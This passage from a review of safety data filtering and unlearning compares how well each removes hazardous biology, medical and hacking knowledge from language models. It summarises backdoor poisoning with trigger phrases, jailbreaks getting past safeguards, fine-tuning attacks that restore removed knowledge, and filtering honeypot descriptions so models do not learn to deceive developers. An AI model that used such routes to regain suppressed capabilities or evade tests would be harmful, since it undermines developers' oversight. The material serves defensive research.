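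A developer can also keep the flagged documents and change what the model learns from them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a classifier flagged documents that made up 5.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus. The researchers inserted a short first-person reflection, 53 tokens long on average, into each of these documents and into a matching amount of harmless text. Each reflection comments on the text in light of a written set of values. For a comparison model, they masked the loss on every flagged document, which filters out the documents without changing the order of the data. The models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the comparison model.

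Annotation greatly reduces the damage from false alarms, because a harmless page stays in the corpus with one unnecessary comment added. This matters for a classifier whose most severe labels were mostly wrong in the audit described earlier. The model still learns whatever the document teaches, however, so annotation can influence its values but doesn't keep hazardous knowledge from it.

False alarms do more harm when a developer also trains against the flagged text, as in *DETER*, because the model may lose a harmless document and also be trained against its contents. *DETER* points out that the best text to train against may differ from the text a filter should remove. A developer could therefore use a low threshold for removing text and a high one for choosing text to train against.

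### The costs of removing too much

O'Brien and colleagues published random examples of what the weak filter removed from the last phase of training. Some came from biomedical papers, including work on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and lung transplants. Others were not about biology: a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter also removed United Nations sentences about drought, paired with their French translations. The team had trained ModernBERT only on English and suspects that this caused many false alarms on translation exercises. A developer with a multilingual corpus would probably see more false alarms, and would need keywords in every language.

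A filter is most likely to weaken a model's knowledge of the harmless subjects closest to the one it removes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could offer the filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch, because adding the missing subject back later takes fairly little compute compared with pretraining.

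The loss can also affect some groups of people more than others. Developers discovered this with filters for toxic and sexual language, long before they built filters for weapons knowledge. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reviews this older work. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues documented that word lists like the one used on the C4 web corpus also removed non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. Other researchers found that hate-speech classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes and misread slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed.

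Stranisci and colleagues then audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters were lists of slurs and of sexual terms, and the other two were trained classifiers. The percentages here are shares of the sentences that at least one filter flagged. The list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The slur list differed slightly in the other direction, flagging 3.5% and 5.7%. For sentences about Central Americans, the list of sexual terms flagged 99%, while one trained classifier flagged 8% and the other 0.4%.

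These percentages show that filters with overlapping aims can treat the same text very differently. They don't show how often filters remove such sentences from a corpus, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences, and according to the audit, they would have kept 88.5% of the text that a filter had flagged. This doesn't mean that the filters' precision on the web is 11.5%, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and chatbot safety classifiers disagreed. The students also judged isolated sentences, whereas a pretraining filter usually keeps or removes whole documents.

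The benefit of filtering, which might justify these losses, is also less certain for toxic language than for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model can be rude or compliant without learning any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer should therefore be more willing to accept false alarms in a filter for pathogen research than in one for offensive language.

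### What developers disclose

Most of the large developers filter their training data for safety in some basic way, according to Rathi and Radford, but their documents seldom give outsiders enough information to judge the filter. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) calls the pretraining data "a general purpose data corpus" and then describes refusal training and filters on users' input. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published more than a year later, gives more detail. It lists the categories its developer filtered and says that the filters redacted some content, especially personal data, instead of deleting it. It also says that the developer removed duplicate text to reduce memorisation. But its section on safety filtering gives no thresholds, amounts removed or error rates.

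Smaller projects often publish more. *From Data to Device* gives the exact cut-off of its profanity filter, so anyone with the same word list could repeat that step. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* releases its code, data and models, and reports an unfavorable audit of its own classifier.

Developers have a reason to withhold some details, since a collection of everything a hazard filter had caught would save an attacker a great deal of searching. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed, and they redacted parts of their prompts that contained information about biological threats. Developers have no such reason to withhold the share of text removed, the definition behind the labels or the results of an elusion test, none of which would help anyone find a dangerous document.

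## What a model learns from the documents a filter misses

Recall and prevalence are enough to calculate how many hazardous documents a filter leaves in a corpus, but not how much a model learns from them. Researchers can measure this directly by training models on corpora with known filter errors and testing what each model has learned. Each corpus requires training a new model from scratch, so researchers have done this only with small models and harmless subjects.

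### Experiments with deliberate errors

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, varied the miss rate directly. They used TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation by Claude 3 Haiku. The Spanish stories were what the filter was meant to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could simulate a filter with any recall. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on whatever the filter let through and measured how badly it predicted Spanish, so a high loss meant that the filter had worked. The loss dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through.

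Missed documents made up a much larger share of the remaining text in this experiment than they would after hazard filtering. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens, so a filter with 99% recall still let through some 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of the remaining text. In the example corpus from earlier sections, a filter with 98% recall leaves one hazardous document in 46,000, so the missed Spanish was almost 700 times as dense. Missed stories also reinforce one another because nearly all use the same common words and grammar, whereas missed papers on pathogens might each describe a different technique. The result shows that a model can learn a lot from a small percentage of misses, but it's a poor basis for predicting what a model would learn from 8,000 scattered documents.

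The experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* combined misses with false alarms. Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with a fixed probability, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones dropped out. If the classifier is right about a share $a$ of tokens and the experimenter flips a share $r$ of its labels, the error rate is:

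$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so the error rate was 11% with no flips and would be about 19% with one label in ten flipped. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level and measured the slowdown, the factor by which filtering reduces the value of training compute for learning medicine. It followed a power law:

$$\text{slowdown} \propto e^{-k}$$

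Here $k$ is a positive constant. Under such a law, doubling the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor whether the rate goes from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The first few percentage points of error therefore cause most of the reduction in the slowdown, and if a filter is already poor, making it slightly worse reduces the slowdown only a little more.

Random flips spread the misses evenly across medicine, but a real classifier may miss most of a single subfield. Neither experiment tested such concentrated misses, which may matter most for weapons.

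A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold. Rathi and Radford conclude from the threshold experiments described earlier that even bad classifiers can make effective filters if the developer has enough compute, though the model loses some general ability. But they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so their conclusion about bad ones is an extrapolation. It also assumes that target text scores higher than harmless text. If a classifier gives a Portuguese protocol the same near-zero score as a Portuguese recipe, no threshold will separate them.

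Missed documents also differ in how much a model learns from them. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how strongly individual training tokens influenced a model's output, and found large differences even within one document. Rathi and Radford suggest that future filters could select text by its estimated influence on a skill instead of by its subject, which might catch text that a subject classifier misses.

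### Whether larger models need better filters

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour, gives some reason to think that filters must improve as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection.

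If ordinary misses worked like poison, the demands on a filter would be severe. Suppose $m$ missed documents are enough to teach a model something dangerous. To keep the misses below $m$, a filter needs:

$$r > 1 - \frac{m}{N\pi}$$

where $N$ is again the number of documents, $\pi$ the prevalence and $r$ the recall. With 400,000 hazardous documents and $m = 250$, recall must exceed 99.94%. In a corpus ten times larger with the same prevalence, it must exceed 99.994%. The audit of 138,000 documents described earlier could not have confirmed either figure, since its interval for recall ran from 94.4% to 99.6%.

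The slowdowns that Rathi and Radford measured are more encouraging, since they grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters. Because the filter stayed the same while the training data grew, the largest model must have seen about 30 times as many missed tokens as the smallest, yet its slowdown was greater.

The two findings are compatible, partly because a slowdown is a relative measure. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with training compute $C$ as $\alpha C^{-\beta}$, and a filtered model's loss falls more slowly, as $\alpha' C^{-\beta'}$ with $\beta' < \beta$. This is the pattern Rathi and Radford report. Let $C_{\text{eq}}$ be the compute with which an unfiltered model would match the filtered one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

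$$C_{\text{eq}} \propto C^{\beta'/\beta}, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eq}}} \propto C^{\,1-\beta'/\beta}$$

If $\beta'$ were half of $\beta$, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise both the slowdown and $C_{\text{eq}}$ tenfold. The larger filtered model would know as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with ten times the compute of the one that matched the smaller filtered model. Filtering would hold back a larger share of what the model could have learned, but the model would still learn more. A developer worried about a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through a protocol, needs to track $C_{\text{eq}}$, because it can rise past the point where the model has that skill even as the slowdown increases.

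Poisoned documents also differ from ordinary misses in content. A poisoner writes every document to teach the same association, and can choose a trigger that appears almost nowhere else, so that no other text weakens the association. Ordinary misses weren't written for that purpose, so 250 of them might describe 250 different experiments, and competence in virology depends on thousands of connected facts. Souly and colleagues' result applies better to misses that repeat one another, such as 250 copies or translations of a single protocol.

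Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse. Sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would become more effective as models grow to a certain size and less effective beyond it. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models above 7 billion parameters. Until someone runs them, the trend up to 1.8 billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

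### Confining what the misses teach

Instead of trying to catch every target document, a developer can limit what the missed ones teach. Cloud and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their method makes knowledge of the target domain collect in a few chosen parameters during training, and the developer deletes those parameters afterwards. It works by altering the gradient, the set of adjustments to the weights that the training algorithm computes from each batch of text. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which has four steps:

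1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target domain. In the TinyStories model, this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each word separately.
2. A classifier sorts the text into three groups: text it confidently marks as target, text it confidently marks as harmless, and everything else.
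3. On text marked as target, the training algorithm computes the full gradient but sets it to zero for all unreserved parameters, so that only the reserved ones change. On text marked as harmless, it switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

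The original method blocks the gradient earlier in the computation, which distorts updates to parameters it should leave alone. More target knowledge also ends up in the rest of the network, partly because the method masks only some layers.

A missed document usually ends up in the mixed group, where it can change any parameter, but most of its effect falls on the reserved ones. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this and called it absorption. They expected that once labelled examples had made the reserved parameters specialise in the target domain, unlabelled examples from that domain would mostly update the same parameters.

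To check the prediction, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, turned off the masking and measured the size of the updates that new stories would make to each set of parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger updates to the reserved parameters than English stories did. For the unreserved parameters, the updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish, so update size can't fully explain why those parameters learned so little Spanish. The team suspects that the direction of the updates also matters.

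They then measured how much the misses taught. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For an SGTM model whose reserved parameters they had deleted, they read off the number of Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss. Leakage is that number as a share of the tokens the classifier missed:

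$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{target tokens the classifier missed}}$$

Ordinary filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter missed. In the main example, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as a model trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. An ordinary filter would have needed a recall of about 99.87% to match what SGTM achieved with a recall of 80%.

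For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. If the trend continued, larger models would tolerate worse classifiers, the opposite of what the poisoning result suggests for ordinary filtering. But an eightfold range of sizes is weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger.

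SGTM makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, SGTM suppressed the language almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model's English was only about as good as an ordinary filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers with many combinations of recall and false positive rate. SGTM's advantage over filtering was greatest at recalls of 40% to 80%, and it harmed English most when the classifier was nearly perfect, so developers with excellent classifiers have the least reason to use it.

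A second experiment used real labelling errors. The team trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain, and labelled each article with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. An article labelled as medicine may still contain a lot of biology, so the team compared SGTM with both a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could skip and still reach the same loss.

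| Text tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% to a 100-fold one. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. The filters have negative penalties because Shilov and colleagues kept the length of training constant, so the filtered models were trained on additional general articles in place of the removed ones. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and 6% in another, would be expensive in a frontier training run.

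Loss can exaggerate how much a model has forgotten, since a model that merely gives all biology terms very low probabilities will have a high loss on biology. The team corrected for this by adjusting each token's overall probability before measuring loss. They found that the errors were spread across many biology tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones. The models were still too small for tests like WMDP, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, probably a much larger share than weapons-related text has in a real corpus.

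SGTM could also give vetted users a version with the reserved parameters intact, but the developer has to trade that version's capability against the safety of the one for everybody else. Under the standard settings, the vetted users' version was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, but deleting the reserved parameters then produced a penalty of only 88%, less than the weak filter achieved.

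### Inferring and looking up what is missing

Even a filter with perfect recall might fail, because a capable model could work out the missing knowledge or find it on the web. Scientists derived every known hazard from more general knowledge, so in principle a model could too. To prevent such derivation, a developer would have to remove much of biology and chemistry from the training data, which would make the model far less useful.

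The risk that a model will reconstruct filtered facts depends on the subject. Nobody can deduce from a textbook which of 20 published protocols fails in practice, because finding out requires trying them. A model could much more easily reconstruct a result that follows from a few general principles. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance on the cloze version of WMDP while keeping their general knowledge, so they evidently did not reconstruct the missing facts. But they had only 6.9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning at length, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current frontier model could infer.

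A model can look up information missing from its training data more easily than it can derive it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. A model with a search tool can fetch such information itself. An agent that can plan a long task, carry it out and correct its own mistakes may help a great deal even if the user supplies every document. Defenders of filtering can reply that anyone able to find the documents has less need of the model, but that reply was stronger when chatbots mostly restated what they had read.

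Rathi and Radford also reply that a model lacking the knowledge would have to reason at length before answering, which would give a safety classifier that checks the reasoning much more evidence. But this doesn't help with open models, where developers depend most on filtering, because users can switch the classifier off.

Filtering can also help protect closed models, because no safeguard against the use of hazardous information is fully reliable. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguard extracts less of that information from a model that learned less of it in training. Filtering would be redundant if a safeguard reliably stopped a model from using hazardous documents it had looked up, since the same safeguard would stop it from using what it had memorised.

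Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a comparison that bears on these objections. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and practice tasks of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's in-house test, in which the model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker.

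A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

This effect is much weaker than the effect of filtering on biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*, and the timing of the filtering may be one reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier reports that the company removed security data from the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro therefore probably retained what K3 had learned about hacking during its original pretraining. The filter may also have missed relevant text.

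Even a perfect filter applied from the start might have left much of the skill, because writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, tracking what happens in memory, and testing one guess after another. The test also supplies the code and a hint in the prompt, so it measures what a model can work out from them more than what it remembers. To find out how much each factor contributed, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model on filtered data. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and repeating its pretraining would take an enormous amount of compute.

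### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well on dispositions, such as a tendency to insult people, than on factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to how few documents contain a precise fact, as described in the previous section. Rathi and Radford add an explanation based on safety training after pretraining. They cite Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025, not the WMDP team), among others, who found that models trained on less toxic text are less toxic but harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Models that have read more toxic text can be better at recognising it.

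Medicine is different because a filter can remove its vocabulary, which leaves the model with the easy task of telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. To recognise an insult, a model has to know how people use those words to insult each other, and the filter has removed many of the examples the model would have learned this from.

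Rathi and Radford tested the medical half of this explanation by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to distinguish medical tokens from others. The classifier performed only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. This suggests that a model can lack medical knowledge and still recognise medical text. They did not run the same experiment with toxicity, so the contrast between the two depends on comparing their results with other teams' work on other models.

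A miss also matters less when the filter is meant to prevent a disposition, such as rudeness, rather than remove dangerous knowledge. A missed protocol may contain the one step an attacker lacks, but another rude forum thread changes little if the model can learn rudeness from novels and film scripts that no sensible filter would remove. Higher recall then helps less, and it may be better to keep the toxic text and mark it. Some researchers have done this with special tokens, and the written reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are a more elaborate form of the same idea.

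Some proposed filters target both knowledge and dispositions. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filters that make models less likely to deceive their developers, for example by removing stories about AI systems that turn against people, or information about honeypots, the staged temptations that developers use to test models. Removing most of the documents that explain how honeypots work could plausibly keep a model from learning those specific facts, but the model could still pick up a disposition to deceive from almost any novel.

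## Filtering before training compared with unlearning afterwards

A developer who finds a gap in the filter or learns of a new hazard after training must either train a new model or use unlearning on the existing one. Unlearning usually needs a tiny fraction of the compute. Several teams have tested filtering and unlearning on similar models, mostly by measuring how easily further training restores the removed knowledge.

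### How unlearning acts on a trained model

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to make a trained model perform worse on the forget set, the text to suppress. It adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training, so that this text becomes harder to predict. The objective doesn't limit how bad the predictions become, so the damage tends to spread well beyond the forget set.

RMU instead pulls the model's activations for text it is meant to forget towards a target. CUT, the earlier version, derived this target from pairs of prompts, but the version researchers now use as a baseline uses a random vector. The later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with the text, so the model can't produce a sensible answer from it.

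Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also has a forget term and a retain term. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the forget term turns the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. If $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations before and after the change, training aims for:

$$\frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{old}} \rVert} \approx 0 \;\text{ on forget text}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} \approx h_{\text{old}} \;\text{ on retain text}$$

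The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the vectors are at a right angle. At a right angle, a later layer that reads information along the old direction should get none. RMU specifies where the activations should end up, whereas circuit breaking only requires them to move away from their old direction.

Circuit breaking makes this change with low-rank adapters. For a weight matrix $W$, the method trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. O'Brien and colleagues put such adapters in six layers spread through the network. Because $W$ itself is unchanged, later training that cancels $BA$ would restore the original model. The team also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to draw out the unwanted answers and trains the model to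 withhold them anyway.

A filter has to catch nearly every hazardous document in the corpus, but the forget set used for unlearning can be a sample. A model processes related texts in similar ways, so a change trained on some of them usually affects the others. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) shrank the forget set, and the unlearned models distinguished harmful from harmless uses of a subject about as well as before. The sample must still cover every subfield, since unlearning may not affect a subfield that the sample omits. Its labels also need high precision, since unlearning trains the model against any harmless document in the set.

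The choice of retain set also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medical papers as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old literature, as the retain set. Nothing in RMU's objective therefore preserved the model's knowledge of biology, the subject where performance is most likely to drop when a model unlearns medicine.

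### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Researchers can test tamper resistance by fine-tuning a protected model on the missing subject. A model that has only stopped using its knowledge might recover much faster than one that never learned the subject and has to learn it from scratch.

The most direct evidence that unlearned models still have the knowledge comes from fine-tuning them on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats. The models protected by circuit breaking soon answered WMDP's biology questions again, although the articles had not taught them the answers. The filtered models didn't improve. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation suggested by Jain and colleagues in 2023, that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

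O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP's biology forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking baselines. The test was demanding because some of WMDP's questions come from the same papers as the forget set. The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so it is unknown how much more fine-tuning the filtered models would have withstood. The filtered models were weaker against direct disturbances to their activations, which raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, though not their cloze scores. The team suspects that the disturbances improved the models' guessing.

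Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on biology text and counted the tokens needed to bring each model's loss on biology down to that of the unfiltered model. After RMU, this took 13 million tokens. It took 85 million after the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and 92 million after the strict filter. Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking, matched the strict filter. The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning took more than 60% of that amount after filtering and about a tenth after RMU.

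Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for ordinary document filtering. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token replacement 13 times as many. The model unlearned with RMU started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once. RMU's resistance to fine-tuning also fell faster than filtering's as the models grew.

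All three teams found filtering harder to undo than unlearning. The advantage ranged from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold, and within one study it depended heavily on the kind of filter.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, published in November 2026, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi tested an approach that combines filtering with a form of unlearning. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top ones, amounting to 20% of the corpus. They then used the most medical part of the removed text, 5% of the corpus, as a negative example during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps came one step of gradient ascent. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

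$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(x_{\text{kept}}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla \ell(x_{\text{removed}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is its loss on a batch of text and $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary step. The constant $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest, which had 1.03 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest model. The losses are measured before any fine-tuning, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, it took to bring the loss on other PubMed text down to the unfiltered model's.

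| Method | Medical exam loss | Biology exam loss | General loss | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the model with RMU did worst on medical exams, but it recovered with about a fourteenth of the text that the suppressed model needed. A model's exam score after unlearning is thus a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn the material. Glarou and Jaggi found clearer evidence of this when they shared the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients, which steady its steps, between ordinary training and suppression. In a small model, sharing increased the rise in medical loss from 0.47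 to 10.99, but the model also became far worse at biology. Nearly all the extra medical loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model recovered slightly sooner than one with separate averages.

Suppression helped more in larger models. It multiplied the text needed for recovery by 3 in the smallest model (113 million parameters) and by 20 in the largest. RMU multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5 at every size. With document filtering alone, the text needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest, although the largest had nine times as many parameters and was trained on about nine times as much text. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and changed $c$ for the largest one, so the exact trend is uncertain.

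None of these defences withstood much fine-tuning. If a medical paper is about 7,000 tokens long, 0.10 million tokens is about 14 papers and 2.09 million is about 300. The larger amount is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model had lost its advantage over the token-filtered one by the end of the longest fine-tuning run.

### Why the token counts don't form a ranking

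Filtered models withstood 305 million tokens in one study and recovered after 0.10 million in another. The studies differ in almost everything that affects the count:

| Study | Model size | Training tokens | Knowledge removed | Measure of recovery | Unlearning applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Biothreat-related biology | Accuracy on WMDP questions | Unfiltered model |
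| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 3.7 billion | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Unfiltered model |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion | Medicine | Loss on PubMed papers | Unfiltered model |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | about 21 billion | Medicine | Loss on PubMed papers | Filtered model |

How recovery is measured probably matters most. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, so their fine-tuned models had to learn biology to catch up. In *DETER*, the models were pretrained on educational web pages, but both the fine-tuning text and the test came from PubMed. A few papers could teach a model the style of journal prose, which would lower its loss on PubMed without teaching it much medicine. The unfiltered model that set the target had not been fine-tuned on PubMed. Learning a style helps less on an exam about specific facts,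 which may partly explain why the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning for so long.

As the last column shows, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU in *DETER* to a model they had already filtered. RMU raised that model's resistance by about half, from 0.10 million tokens to 0.15 million. This result doesn't show how RMU would do alone, so it doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's experiment, in which RMU did worse than document filtering.

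Two studies of the same subject can disagree even when they use the same kind of corpus and fine-tuning text. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token replacement was nearly nine times as resistant to fine-tuning as document filtering, but in *DETER* it was only about twice as resistant. The studies differed in model size, optimiser and how they set their filters' thresholds, and no experiment has established which of these differences matters. Comparisons between methods within one study are therefore informative, but a developer can't use the token counts to predict how much fine-tuning their own model would withstand.

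The difficulty of an attack also depends on compute and the supply of good text. O'Brien and colleagues' 305-million-token run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They argue that good text would be the bottleneck, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The small quantities of text in *DETER* weaken that argument somewhat, but lowering the loss on general medical prose is much easier than learning a specific, poorly documented technique.

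### Text supplied in the prompt

Unlearning has a clear advantage when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's forget set. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In an "open-book" version of the test, each prompt included the abstract.

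The filtered models did well on the open-book test, much like the unfiltered one, because filtering removes facts from the training data but leaves the model able to use them when they appear in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed the test even though the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text that resembles the forget set, including text in the prompt.

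The two defences therefore complement each other, and models with both did best overall. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples and to disturbances of its activations. It may also have helped slightly against fine-tuning. But no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned on suitable text and then given the right documents in an open-book test, so someone with an open model and these materials could overcome all of them.

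Blocking supplied text isn't always desirable. A vaccine researcher may want help with the kind of paper that circuit breaking prevents a model from reading. A filtered model can still read such papers, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents.

### Damage to harmless knowledge

Most unlearning benchmarks test for lost abilities with general exams, which may not reveal damage to harmless knowledge of the unlearned subject. Kale and Harris built *ConceptGuard* to measure this damage. It contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 subjects that have both kinds of use, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. GPT-5 picked out the subjects and wrote the harmless texts, and two graduate students checked about 1,000 of its subject labels.

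Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both halves of each pair and then applied unlearning to the harmful half. For two of the models, they also fine-tuned a fresh copy on the harmless half alone. This copy shows what a perfect filter at the fine-tuning stage would achieve. Another language model graded the answers to new questions for harmfulness and helpfulness. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

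| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU removed most of the harmful behaviour but also some of the helpfulness, and achieved half the separation of the model that had never seen the harmful texts. Gradient ascent suppressed harmful answers further but made the model nearly useless on the same subjects. In *DETER*, the same objective did little general damage, probably because ordinary training after each suppression step could repair it.

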